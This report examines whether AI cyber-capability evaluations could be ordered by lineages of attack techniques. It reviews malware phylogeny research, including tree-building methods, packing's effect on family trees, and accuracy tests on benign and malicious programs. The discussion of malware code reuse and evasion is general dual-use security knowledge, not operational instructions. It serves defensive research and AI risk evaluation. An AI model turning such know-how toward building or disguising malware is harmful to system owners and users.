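# Organizing AI cyber-uplift evaluations around lineages of attack techniques

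## The question and the ideas it joins

Companies that build large AI models test how much the models could help someone attack computer systems. Security researchers have spent decades working out how malicious programs (malware) descend from one another, including whose code an author copied and in what order the versions came. Evaluators could combine the two kinds of work by arranging their tests along lines of descent among attack methods, and treating a model's success with older methods as a warning about which newer ones it is likely to manage next. Whether this would work is an open question, and stating it precisely requires terms from both fields.

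### Uplift and capability

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI access than without it. Measuring it requires human participants, or at least a good estimate of what people can do without AI. A capability, by contrast, is a property of the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, treats a cybersecurity capability as the ability to apply security knowledge and know-how towards a particular goal. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do that, alone or with tools. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* also separates a skill from the setting in which it is used. Gathering information about a target from outside is very different from gathering it after a break-in, so a model that scores well in one setting may not score well in the other.

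Measuring a model's capability can overstate or understate the uplift it provides. A model might write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) but add nothing for a specialist who could have written it in an afternoon. Another might fail every complete attack that evaluators set it, yet get a novice past the one step where novices usually give up.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use "uplift" and finds that their definitions contradict one another. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the word only for bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses it, and has applied it to the change in performance from one model version to the next, which this report calls a change in capability.

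*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), also distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. A history of attack methods bears mainly on capability uplift. It could suggest what will become possible, but it offers little information about how many phishing messages an attacker sends per hour.

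### Why developers measure both

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each member has published a safety framework, its plan for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how these companies turn a vague worry into a specific test. A company typically starts from the worst outcomes, often with a past disaster such as the NotPetya malware in mind, and writes scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the likely damage. It lays out the attack chain, the sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's final aim. Then it looks for bottlenecks, the steps that most limit how often or how cheaply the attack succeeds. The company focuses its tests on these steps because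 AI help would matter most there.

Companies use the results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold at which they have promised closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The Forum finds that two thresholds recur across its members. One is whether the model could significantly help someone with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack, and the other is whether it could run a whole attack with no human involved. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold referred to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, while one of Meta's referred to the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network.

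No single kind of test covers both. Automated capability evaluations are easy to repeat across many models, but they leave out the human user, whom controlled trials include. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, which describes uplift studies as comparisons between a group with access to the model and a group without. These trials don't settle how much uplift is too much, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what "significant" means.

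The least rigorous part of the procedure is anticipating misuse that has not happened yet. For this, the Forum suggests scenario-planning workshops and tabletop exercises, which rely on the informed imagination of experts. A historical record of how attack methods develop from one another could give those experts a firmer basis for their reasoning.

### What a lineage could describe

A lineage is a record of which items descend from which earlier ones. The items might be programs, vulnerabilities or techniques, and the evidence for descent is very different in each case.

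Lineages of programs are the well-studied kind. In January 2025, Jeon et al. (*Tracking the IoT botnet's bloodline*, 2025) identified a previously unreported bot that had infected over a million internet-connected devices. They recognised it as a variant of the malware family Gafgyt. A malware family is a group of programs that researchers judge to share ancestry, usually because they share code.

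*Malware Lineage in the Wild* (Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea by defining a lineage as a directed graph with no loops. Each node is one version of a program, represented by its set of functions, F (separate blocks of code that each do a job). An arrow from version A to version B means that B derives from A, and the two must share at least one function (F(A) ∩ F(B) ≠ ∅). If A leads to B and B leads to C, A and C may still share no functions. In the Picsys family, 131 collected samples came down to three versions. The oldest had 16 functions, and its successor kept all of them and added 351.

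A phylogeny is a tree or network of descent that researchers infer from similarities among the items they can observe. *MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) defines the leaves of the tree as real malware samples and the branching points as hypothetical ancestors that nobody has observed. Ul Haq and colleagues also had to infer their lineages, because malware authors do not publish version histories, so phylogenies and lineages are less distinct than they sound. One important formal difference is that a tree gives each item a single parent, while the graph of Ul Haq and colleagues allows several. A phylogeny that allows several parents is called a phylogenetic network.

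Items with several parents arise through recombination, which joins parts or techniques from separate sources into a new program or attack chain. One example is Mirai, the malware behind a 2016 attack that disrupted Twitter and Netflix. According to the history that Amalan and colleagues cite, Mirai's authors took their scanning component from an earlier family, Bashlite. Mirai joins that component to attack functions that Bashlite lacks. A later family, MooBot, is a modification of Mirai rather than a recombination, because it kept Mirai's entire attack framework and extended it.

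Vulnerabilities are different from attack techniques. *Attack Techniques and Threat Identification for Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines them as flaws in code, each with its own public identifier, and notes that an attacker still needs a tool or technique to exploit one. A flaw can also have a history, as when a developer copies faulty code into a second product, but that history is part of the victims' software, and a patch can end it.

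An attack technique is a general way of reaching one attack goal, rather than a particular program that carries it out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decoy computer systems and language models, describes the usual three levels. A tactic is the attacker's objective, such as reconnaissance, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it the "why" of a technique. A technique is a method of achieving that objective, such as scanning a machine for open ports, and a procedure is the exact command or code. MITRE, a non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of tactics, techniques and procedures.

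Malware researchers study procedures, because code is what they can collect and compare, whereas the proposal is about techniques. The history of a technique need not match the history of the code that implements it, since unrelated programs can use the same technique and a single program can use dozens.

### The proposal, and whether anyone has tried it

The strongest version of the argument rests on the premise that attackers seldom start from nothing. They inherit code, share toolkits and adapt what already works, so their methods probably develop in the same way. If most new techniques are old ones with a change, or two old ones combined, then a model that has mastered the old techniques already has most of what the new ones require. For example, trying passwords stolen from one website on another looks like a descendant of plain password guessing, so a model that can guess passwords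 reliably should need to learn little more to try stolen ones.

An evaluator with a reliable lineage of techniques could then mark which ones a model performs, find the immediate descendants it does not yet perform, and expect the next gains there. An overall score can't show this, because a model that passes 60% of a test suite may be close to passing the remaining tasks or far from it. The lineage would also show where to write new tests before the old ones stop being informative, a problem the Frontier Model Forum reports for existing benchmarks. If a likely next technique is at a bottleneck, a company would know in advance which trial with human participants to prepare.

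In malware research, Amalan and colleagues express a similar hope, that phylogenetic analysis could help defenders spot emerging lineages before they spread. They tested only whether the order of descent in their tree matched the order in which existing samples had first appeared. Forecasting depends on getting that order right, but also requires much more.

Searches of preprints and the web, but not news reports, found no published evaluation that orders its tasks by how attack techniques developed from earlier ones. The proposal combines ideas from separate literatures, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

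Some published work comes close to organising evaluations by lineage. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks and built their evaluation around seven typical attack chains and the bottlenecks in each. These chains follow the order of steps within an attack rather than the descent of one technique from another.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) use families and a tree in *Capture the Flags*. They take capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles that a solver completes by finding a hidden string, and turn each one into a family of 24 versions, including the original, by rewriting the code without changing what it does. The same exploit strategy solves every version in a family, so each tree covers only one technique. This makes it a good test of whether a model's skill is robust, but it cannot show how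 a model moves from one technique to the next.

Outside security, *CurLL* (2025) describes a test of language models that includes a graph of skills, with arrows from simpler skills to those that build on them. Prerequisites may be closer to what a forecaster needs than ancestry. However, a language model guessed the arrows and got some wrong, in one case making an English skill the prerequisite for a science skill from an earlier stage of development.

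### What would have to be true

The proposal rests on three assumptions:

1. Techniques have a line of descent that researchers can recover.
2. Models acquire abilities in an order related to that descent.
3. Recombination does not swamp the signal.

The first is doubtful because techniques leave little evidence of their parentage. Two programs with the same unusual function probably share a source, but two attackers with the same idea may have had it independently or read the same article. *Phylogenetics of computer viruses* (2014), a blog post by a specialist in evolutionary networks, adds that people who make artifacts can borrow from the distant past as easily as from the present, so a technique's parent may be decades older than the technique itself. Even when the code is available, it is hard to establish which program borrowed from which. For example, the tree of Amalan and colleagues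 lists Bashlite among Mirai's descendants, although in the history they cite, Mirai borrowed from Bashlite.

*LogPrécis* (2023), a system for analysing records of attack sessions, comes closest to tracing descent above the level of code. It reduces each session to a sequence of tactics, then counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. The researchers used this count to trace a new attack to its "closest ancestor", which it seemed to extend with extra commands for keeping access to the machine. This is encouraging, but the match pointed to shared attack code, so the similarity in tactics may only reflect descent between programs.

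As for the second assumption, attackers developed their techniques over decades, but a language model is trained on much of that history at once, so there is no obvious reason for it to learn the older material first. Later items are also not always harder. The bot that Jeon et al. found in 2025 was simpler than its relatives because it could not spread itself and accepted only six commands.

The experiment by Honarvar and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well models' skill with a technique transfers to altered code when the technique stays the same. They ran 13 configurations of models released between June and December 2025. The models scored 96% when the code had new variable names and added comments, and 28% after a tool had scrambled it. Newer models would presumably do better, but such a large gap within a single technique suggests that anyone basing a forecast on the distance between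 ancestor and descendant techniques would first need to measure that distance carefully.

The same experiment is relevant to recombination. Adding redundant loops, conditions or functions separately left scores between 88% and 95%. Adding all of these together with comments, while keeping the code about as long as before, lowered the score to 64%. The parallel is loose because these are disguises, not attack techniques, but it suggests that a model may struggle with a combination of parts it can handle separately.

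The assumption also requires attackers to favour a small share of the possible combinations of techniques. A catalogue of 200 techniques contains 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible triples. If attackers combined techniques freely, almost every new attack chain would descend from something the model already does, so the forecast would include nearly every chain and be of no use.

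Evidence from real misuse suggests that combining techniques is becoming the important part of an attack. Anthropic examined 832 cases from accounts it had banned and concluded that attackers can now use AI to chain many stages of an attack together. In a more detailed account, Anthropic expects the techniques an attacker requests to become a weaker guide to risk, and the scaffold to be a better one. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An attack that uses only old techniques adds no new entry to a lineage of techniques, even if the attacker has become much more capable.

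## Malware family trees tested against known histories

The assumption that researchers can recover a line of descent is easiest to check with programs, because some have a recorded history. An open-source project publishes each version with its date, so a researcher can shuffle the versions, reconstruct their order from the code alone and count the mistakes. Dumitras and Neamtiu (2011) point out in *Experimental Challenges in Cyber Security* that, for most malware, only its writers know the true history. Researchers have therefore tested their methods on benign programs, on the few malware families whose history they could obtain, and on variants they made themselves.

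### From code to distances

To build a phylogeny, researchers choose features to compare, compute a distance between every two programs, join the nearest ones, and place a root. The features might be whole functions or n-grams, which are short runs of n instructions. In *Malware Phylogeny Generation using Permutations of Code*, Karim, Walenstein and colleagues (2005) proposed a looser feature, the n-perm, which ignores the order of the instructions inside each run. Two programs can therefore still match after a malware author swaps neighbouring instructions. For example, the sequence *abcab* contains three different 3-grams (*abc*, *bca* and *cab*) but only one 3-perm.

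The distance then measures how much two sets of features differ. Jang, Woo and Brumley (2013), in *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference*, mostly used a simple count:

d(A, B) = (number of features in A but not B) + (number of features in B but not A)

If A has features {1, 2, 3} and B has {1, 2, 4, 5}, the distance between them is 3. A distance matrix is a table of these distances for every pair. The tree-building methods described below use only this matrix, so they cannot recover anything the features miss.

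Packing can badly distort a malware family tree. Malware authors pack a program to hide it from virus scanners, by compressing or encrypting its code and attaching a short routine that restores it when the program runs. Karim and colleagues packed samples of two worms, Bagle and Skudex, with two different packing tools and built a tree from the raw bytes. Many of the packed samples grouped by packing tool rather than by worm. Two Bagle samples packed with the same tool had a similarity of 0.475, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the four packed Bagle samples averaged 0.081. The tree mostly reflected the restoring routines, which are unrelated to who wrote the worm.

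### Two ways to join programs into a tree

The most obvious way to turn a distance matrix into a tree is to join the two nearest programs, treat them as one group, and repeat until only one group is left. UPGMA (the unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean) works like this. Its distance between two groups X and Y is the average over their members:

d(X, Y) = Σ d(x, y) / (|X| × |Y|), summing over every x in X and every y in Y

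Here |X| is the number of programs in X. UPGMA places each join at a height of d(X, Y)/2, which puts every program at the same distance from the root. This is correct only if all branches have changed at the same rate.

Suppose that programs A and B descend from one unseen ancestor, and C and D from another, and that the two ancestors are 1 unit apart. A and C have each changed by 1 unit from their ancestors, but B and D have each changed by 4, perhaps because their authors rewrote more. The distance between two programs is the sum of the branches connecting them, so A and C are 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 apart, and B and D are 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 apart.

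| Pair | Distance | Neighbor-Joining score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | −24 |
| A and C | 3 | −22 |
| A and D | 6 | −22 |
| B and C | 6 | −22 |
| B and D | 9 | −22 |
| C and D | 5 | −24 |

UPGMA joins A and C first, because 3 is the smallest distance. This is wrong, since A and C are close only because neither has changed much. The new group is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 from B and (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 from D, so the next join is a tie, but no later step can separate A from C.

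Neighbor-Joining avoids the mistake by taking into account how far each program is from all the others. For n programs, it gives each pair i and j the score

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) × d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

where R(i) is the sum of the distances from i to every other program. It joins the pair with the lowest score. In the example, R(A) and R(C) are both 14, while R(B) and R(D) are both 20. The score for A and B is therefore 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24, and the score for A and C is 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22. A and B tie with C and D for the lowest score, and joining either pair gives the correct tree.

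The method then replaces the joined pair with a new point u, standing for their unseen ancestor. Its distance to each remaining program k is

d(u, k) = [d(i, k) + d(j, k) − d(i, j)] / 2

After A and B join at u, u is 2 from C and 5 from D, which matches the true history. The branch from i to u has length d(i, j)/2 + [R(i) − R(j)] / [2(n − 2)]. This gives 1 for A and 4 for B, so the method also recovers how much each program changed.

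Neighbor-Joining always finds the right tree when the distances add up exactly along its branches, as they do here. Distances between real programs add up less exactly because authors undo earlier changes or copy code from another family, and both can reduce the distance between far-apart branches. Karim and colleagues used UPGMA, while Amalan and colleagues tried both methods in MalTree.

### Placing the root

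Neighbor-Joining does not show where the tree begins. A tree of four programs has five branches, and the common ancestor could lie on any of them. One way to place the root is to put it halfway along the longest path. In the example, this path runs from B to D and its midpoint falls between the two unseen ancestors, which is correct only because B and D happen to have changed equally. Another way is to include a program known to be a more distant relative and put the root where that program attaches. UPGMA produces a root automatically, but it assumes equal rates of change.

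Both methods also put every sample at the tip of a branch, even when one sample is the parent of another. A symmetric distance cannot show which of two programs came first, because it is the same in both directions.

Jang and colleagues tried to infer which of two programs was the parent from the distance between them. Programs tend to grow, so they counted each deletion twice as much as each addition. The distance from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 4, 5} is then 4 and the distance back is 5, so the smaller program is the more likely parent. This helped a little on malware with a branching history, but it lowered accuracy on benign programs and on malware with a single line of versions.

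### Early tests on malware

Karim and colleagues wanted a similarity measure that would still match a worm to its original after someone had rearranged its code. They took three Bagle worms and reordered each one's instructions, blocks and subroutines by hand without changing what it did. They compared the similarity between each worm and its rearranged copy with the similarity between unrelated malware, in collections of up to 170 programs. The largest gap was 0.91 with n-perms and 0.85 with n-grams, and the gap was larger with n-perms at every collection size.

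This test measures how clearly the distance separates related programs from unrelated ones, based on three pairs of each. A distance that separates them more clearly does not necessarily produce a tree that arranges the related programs more accurately. Karim and colleagues had no expert-made family tree to compare theirs with, and when they inspected the trees by eye, the best n-gram tree looked about as good as the best n-perm tree.

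The researchers did get some outside confirmation of family membership. They added three worms caught on their university's mail server to a tree of named samples, and the tree placed all three among the Bagle worms. Two commercial scanners had labelled one of the three as Elkern, a different virus. Inside one file, the researchers found the same 145 web addresses that the security company Symantec had listed for a particular Bagle variant, and similar checks linked the other two files to Bagle. The tree was apparently right about the family where two scanners were wrong, but these checks don't show which Bagle worm came first.

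Walenstein, Hayes and Lakhotia (2007), in *Phylogenetic Comparisons of Malware*, studied a harder case: Agobot, a bot program that lets an attacker control an infected computer remotely. Its source code had circulated widely and become the basis for many other bots, so they expected a complicated history. They started with about 4,000 bot samples, which unpacking reduced to 1,194 distinct programs. They then added 15 variants that they built from the Agobot source by switching features on and off.

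The result was hard to interpret. Most of the trees mixed samples that a virus scanner had assigned to different families, such as Sdbot and Rbot. When the researchers cut the large tree wherever similarity fell below 0.4, 308 of the 356 cuts isolated a single program. They recalculated part of the tree with a different measure, based on how well two programs compress together, and found the same mixing.

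Walenstein and colleagues offered three possible explanations, which were that the bot authors really had shared code heavily, that the scanner's names were bad, or that the trees were bad. They could use the source code to answer small questions, such as which function had produced a matching stretch in one of their own variants and a wild sample. But they could not tell which explanation was right, because they knew the history of only their 15 variants, not of the other 1,194 programs. They suspected that a tree was the wrong structure for this material and suggested trying networks instead.

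The same three researchers then wrote two generators of artificial malware families, so that they knew the parents of every sample. Jang and colleagues describe one generator as based on mutation and the other as based on the gradual addition of features. The three researchers ran two tree-building systems on several of these artificial histories. The quality of the trees varied greatly between data sets and depended on the kind of evolution simulated. A good result on one collection is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, and many papers in the field had tested their methods on only one collection.

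### Putting versions in order

Jang and colleagues ran a much larger test, applying their system, iLine, to 1,777 versions of benign programs, whose development histories total 110 years, and to 114 malware samples with known histories. The malware came from the Cyber Genome program of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

iLine starts by choosing a root, normally the version with the smallest and least complex code. If the program developed in a single line, iLine adds the version nearest to the root, then the version nearest to that one, and so on. For the features it uses blocks of instructions, first in a simplified form that ignores superficial differences, and then in more detail to break ties. The main score is the share of pairs that end up in the right order, so shuffling the versions at random would score about 50%.

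iLine scored 95.8% for benign programs and 97.8% for malware when the versions formed a single line. Much cruder methods were nearly as accurate for benign programs. Sorting them by the size of the file or of its code section averaged 94.6% to 95.5%. For the text-search program grep, sorting by code size scored 88.3%, while comparing the full instructions scored 77.8%. The latter score rose to 100% only after the researchers simplified the instructions.

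Code size also did well on malware, with scores between 93.3% and 100% across seven families. File size did not always work, because all 17 samples of one worm had files of exactly the same size. An attacker could also easily defeat this measure by padding files. Even so, a high score on a single line of versions mostly confirms that programs tend to grow, and is weak evidence that a method has identified how one version led to another. Anyone testing a lineage of attack techniques would need a similarly crude baseline, such as sorting techniques by complexity.

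The choice of root, or first version, greatly affected iLine's accuracy. With the file-transfer program FileZilla, iLine started from the wrong version and ordered only 51.6% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. When the researchers supplied the correct first version, the score rose to 99.8%. Across the benign programs they had collected precompiled, knowing the root raised average accuracy from 77.8% to 91.8%. With malware, analysts can supply the first version only if they already know the family's history.

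Histories in which authors split and merged lines of development were harder to reconstruct. iLine first gives each version one parent. It then looks for features that the version did not inherit from that parent and links it to other versions that have them. For these histories, an answer about a pair of versions is correct if it identifies which is the ancestor, or that neither is.

On ten benign projects with branches and merges, iLine scored 84.0%. On malware, it scored 69.5% with its standard distance and 72.0% with the best of five distances, which penalises deletions. The paper's abstract gives the higher figure. Both malware figures come from only two families, totalling 30 samples.

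The reconstructed links between versions were less reliable than the reconstructed order. The benign projects had 78 versions on average, and making their reconstructed and true graphs match would have meant deleting an average of 52 links across the two. Evaluations organised by lineage would need these links to find a technique's immediate descendants, because the rough order isn't enough.

Dates helped more than any change of distance measure. When Jang and colleagues gave iLine the true dates, its score on branching malware rose from 69.5% to 87.0% with the standard distance measure. In practice, an analyst would have to use the date each sample was first seen, and defenders may not catch malware in the order it was written.

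### A later test on benign programs

iLine requires an analyst to decide in advance whether a program developed in a single line or with branches, which is usually unknown for malware. Ul Haq and colleagues removed this requirement by using one procedure for both cases. Their method identifies each function by a code that stays the same when someone reorders the instructions. It then joins each version to the one it shares the most functions with, and adds a second parent if enough of the remaining functions came from elsewhere.

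They tested it on 631 releases of 13 open-source Windows programs, and on average it put 95% of pairs in the right order. Their reimplementation of iLine scored 93% on the same programs when set for a single line of descent, and 84% when set for branches. The programs have limited variety, since seven of the 13 belong to the PuTTY remote-access package and three to FileZilla.

The new method scored 64% on the text editor Notepad++, the only program with a branching history, and averaged 98% on the other twelve. iLine's branching procedure scored 76% on Notepad++. One program isn't enough to establish how well either method handles branches, but Jang and colleagues also found a drop.

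| Programs tested | Lines without branches | Branching histories |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, benign | 95.8% | 84.0% |
| Jang and colleagues, malware | 97.8% | 69.5% |
| Ul Haq and colleagues, benign | 98% | 64% |

The method also inferred mergers that never happened. FileZilla's releases form a single line, but the reconstruction contained 18 extra links that gave versions a second parent. The reconstruction still scored 99% for order. A test that counts only correctly ordered pairs can therefore miss false mergers, the kind of error that matters for recombination.

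Small choices about features had large effects. The method correctly ordered 91% of the pairs of versions of fzsftp, a helper program that comes with FileZilla. When the researchers instead required functions to match byte for byte, the score fell to 34%. They could see which choice was better because fzsftp has a published history. With malware, they would have had two very different histories and no way to choose between them.

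### How malware differs from the test cases

Jang and colleagues defend testing on benign programs by arguing that nobody can expect to reconstruct the history of hostile programs before learning how well the methods work under ideal conditions. This is reasonable, and it means that a method's failures on benign programs are more informative than its successes, because malware writers, unlike the developers of a text editor, have reasons to obstruct the reconstruction.

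Some of their obstacles already appear in the DARPA samples. Jang and colleagues also tried using the instructions each malware sample executed when it ran, which should help when the stored code is unreadable. Accuracy on single lines of descent fell from 97.8% to 86.7%, partly because some versions of a worm quit as soon as they detected an analyst's virtual machine, leaving little behaviour to compare.

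Packing is a bigger obstacle, because analysts have to undo it before they can compare anything. Ul Haq and colleagues tested their system on 21 benign programs packed with 18 different tools. On average, it identified 69% of the original functions, and 27% of the functions it reported were not in the original program. The missing code was in memory, but the software that marks where functions begin had failed to detect it.

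Despite these losses, when the researchers packed each version of PuTTY with a randomly chosen tool, the resulting lineage was identical to the one from the unpacked versions. This is likely because the system tended to miss the same functions whichever packing tool they used, so the versions remained comparable. However, the test covered only one program, which had an almost perfectly straight history. It also left out tools that translate a program into a private instruction language, because the original code then never reappears in memory.

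Ul Haq and colleagues then applied the method to 7,793 samples from ten malware families. It reduced them to 293 versions, about one for every 26 samples. This spares analysts from looking at thousands of near-identical files, but without known histories, the researchers could not measure the method's accuracy on these samples.

The number of versions of the Allaple worm is very uncertain. The researchers' preferred way of matching functions reduced the 4,000 samples to 6 versions, but requiring functions to match byte for byte gave 311. The preferred method had found the correct number of versions for all 13 benign programs, which is a good reason to believe the smaller number, but nobody was trying to disguise those programs.

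The other is the Urelas family, whose 206 samples produced 123 versions, 105 of them containing a single sample. The reconstruction has 213 arrows, although 122 would be enough to give each version after the first a parent. The malware's developers may have experimented constantly and merged their work, or many of the extra arrows may be as spurious as FileZilla's. Urelas is one of three families in the collection for which the method inferred both branching and merging, and the only comparable program with a known history was Notepad++.

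## Malware family trees built from samples in the wild

Researchers who study malware from real infections must also decide which samples belong to the same family, which was mostly unnecessary in the tests on known histories. *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019) explains that lineage methods are meant for programs from a single family, so analysts usually sort samples into families first. The three largest reconstructions also look for links between families. This makes them more useful for studying recombination, but their results are harder to check.

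### How researchers linked the samples

*The tangled genealogy of IoT malware* (Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs lineages of malware for internet-connected devices such as home routers and cameras. It uses more than 93,000 samples that people submitted over three and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Cozzi's doctoral thesis, *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware* (2020), gives a fuller account of the same work.

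The team first tried to group the samples by 146 features of their files and behaviour, such as file size and network connections. In the best result, about half of the samples were in clusters with a single family name, but a third were in clusters that also contained a few samples from other families. Behaviour was a particularly poor guide because most Mirai variants go through the same stages after infecting a device, which makes them barely distinguishable, and because two unrelated programs look alike if both crash immediately.

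The team then compared the code itself, treating two samples as closer the more functions they shared. Comparing every pair among the 36,574 samples for ARM processors alone would have required about 669 million comparisons. The team instead used a search method that compares each new sample only with samples likely to be similar, which required about 18.7 million comparisons for the whole collection.

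For each type of processor, Cozzi and colleagues drew a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the samples while keeping the total length of the links as small as possible. Each point is a real sample, not a hypothetical ancestor. The tree has no root or arrows, so it shows which samples are similar but not which came first. The files contain no compilation date, and they considered it more important to detect what changed between samples than to establish their order.

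In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) avoided the difficulties of compiled programs by collecting source code. They gathered 6,032 Windows malware specimens from GitHub, dated 2000 to 2025, and reviewed them by hand. Their genealogy covers only C and C++ programs, of which the collection has 2,259, plus some older specimens from another dataset.

The researchers split each program into functions and counted the grammatical elements in each one, such as assignments, conditions and loops. Functions with similar counts are probably copies, even if someone has renamed all the variables. They added up the matches between each pair of programs, used the dates to decide which was older, and treated a program's main source of reused code as its direct parent.

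The direction of these links therefore depends on GitHub's dates, which may be from long after the code was written. For example, the collection has an unusual peak in 2016, and Li and colleagues suspect that malware authors wrote many of those programs in 2015 and released the source a year later.

### What families borrow and what descendants keep

The Gafgyt, Mirai and Tsunami families dominate the device malware. Cozzi counted functions with a similarity of at least 0.9 and found that Gafgyt shared 189 with Tsunami and 115 with Mirai, while Mirai shared 63 with Tsunami. Capsaicin, a Tsunami variant, and Angels, a Gafgyt variant, both use Mirai's code for picking random internet addresses to infect. Other Tsunami samples contain scanners from Mirai or Gafgyt.

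VPNFilter, which attackers used in targeted campaigns, shared no functions with the other nine of the ten largest families. The likely reason is that anyone could download source code for the three big families. However, VPNFilter's developers had stripped the function names from every sample, which made matches harder to detect. If the availability of source code is the reason, recombination depends heavily on which code has leaked, and a family tree contains no information about future leaks.

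Li and colleagues found borrowing across much longer periods. They traced functions from XOR-USB, a worm from 2009, to an email-monitoring program in 2010, several botnets in 2016 and a hacking tool in 2021. A program's parent can be more than a decade older than the program. The link to the botnets is less certain than the others because the shared function has the same name as a standard startup routine in Microsoft's development tools. The researchers acknowledge that false matches can interfere with the analysis but did not measure how common these are.

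They also found that reused code carries its programming mistakes into new malware. Among the 20 specimens that reused the most code from the Mydoom worm, 65% contained one particular flaw, compared with 7.1% of all the C and C++ specimens. Copying should produce this difference, but it is not independent evidence of descent, because the flaw may be in the same functions that the method matched.

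A descendant does not keep all of its ancestor's capabilities. Jeon et al. followed one branch of Gafgyt through four generations. Demon v1 accepted six commands, Demon v5 accepted seven, and Rebirth and then Rebirth Reborn accepted six each. Only three commands appear in all four. Demon v5 added two attacks on particular kinds of servers, and Rebirth dropped both. An evaluator who assumed that each generation adds to the last would have overestimated what the later bots could do.

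This small lineage has better outside support than most. The researchers found the same developer's signature in all the Demon and Rebirth samples, and the samples' dates matched the order in the graph almost perfectly. The graph alone could not have established the lineage, because its root is the newest sample and its arrows show which sample the researchers compared with which, not which came first.

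### Noise in family labels

Researchers usually take family names from antivirus products, which often name the same sample differently. Cozzi's team used AVClass, a program that looks for the name most products use. The team inspected samples whose label differed from their neighbours' in the tree, and found 62 with the wrong name and 56 for which AVClass had found no common name. These are minimum figures, but even several times as many errors would be a tiny share of the collection.

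The errors matter more than one would expect from their number, because they occur where families have borrowed code from each other. AVClass labelled 12 samples of the Remaiten botnet as Gafgyt, although Remaiten combines code from Tsunami and Gafgyt. Many antivirus products also labelled as Gafgyt samples of a Tsunami variant that had borrowed functions from Mirai. No single family name describes such programs well, so better labelling software would only partly solve the problem.

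For the source-code collection, Li and colleagues obtained scan results for 1,161 executable programs. Only 9.6% received a family name, and the scans missed another 9.9% entirely. The researchers could still trace individual programs, such as Kernelhub, whose reconstructed history links 13 specimens from 1997 to 2025. They consider two later copies that kept the name Kernelhub strong evidence for their method. But almost unchanged copies with the same name are easy to link, so they give little reason to trust the older links.

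### MalTree's test against dates

MalTree, the largest of the three reconstructions, uses 103,883 samples from 538 families. Amalan and colleagues ran each sample in a virtual machine and copied the contents of memory, where packed code is often readable. They then used a neural network, which they had trained to predict family labels, to turn this copy and records of the program's behaviour into a list of 1,000 numbers. The distance between two samples is the Euclidean distance between their lists. Errors in the family labels can therefore alter the distances and the tree built from them.

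To test the tree, the researchers assumed that a sample with a shorter branch has changed less since the common ancestor and is therefore older. Suppose that samples i and j have branches of length L(i) and L(j) from their shared ancestor. If L(i) < L(j), the tree implies that i appeared first. The pair is consistent if VirusTotal also received i before j, and

temporal consistency = consistent pairs / all pairs compared

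The best tree scored 87.1%. Amalan and colleagues compare this with the 50% of pairs that guessing would be expected to get right, and conclude that the tree approximates the real order of evolution. But the score depends heavily on the position of the root and, for UPGMA, on the precision of the dates.

| Position of the root | Neighbor-Joining, by year | Neighbor-Joining, by month | UPGMA, by year | UPGMA, by month |
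|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the method leaves it | 81.1% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 56.9% |
| Next to the oldest sample | 87.1% | 85.3% | 60.1% | 55.3% |
| Midpoint of the longest path | 63.1% | 59.7% | 56.2% | 50.7% |

The 87.1% comes from a tree with its root next to the sample that VirusTotal received first, so the researchers used submission dates both to choose the root and to score the result. Only one of the 103,883 dates determines the root, which is much less serious than giving the method all of them, but the best score still does not measure what can be inferred from the code alone. With no date used to choose the root, the Neighbor-Joining tree scored 81.1% with an arbitrary root and 63.1% with a midpoint root.

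The drop to 63.1% is surprising because Amalan and colleagues describe the score as a comparison of siblings, meaning samples attached to the same immediate ancestor. Moving the root does not change where a sample attaches or how long its branch is, unless the root is on that branch. A score based only on siblings should therefore stay almost the same.

The published pseudocode suggests an explanation. For each sample, it finds the immediate ancestor, collects the leaves below that ancestor and compares them all in pairs. If those leaves include distant descendants, the result depends heavily on where the root is placed. When the root is next to the oldest sample, it is that sample's immediate ancestor, and the leaves below it are the entire collection, which gives about 5.4 billion pairs. These would far outnumber the true sibling pairs. The 87.1% would then mostly show that samples far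 from the oldest one tend to be newer, which is a much weaker result than putting close relatives in the right order.

The UPGMA scores raise another doubt. UPGMA assumes equal rates of change, so it gives siblings branches of equal length. The pseudocode counts ties as errors, so UPGMA should score close to zero, but it scored 86.0% by year and 56.9% by month. The program that produced the scores may have handled ties differently, perhaps by counting a pair as correct when its branches are equal and its dates match. Dates match much more often by year than by month, so in that case the chance level for yearly dates could be well above 50%.

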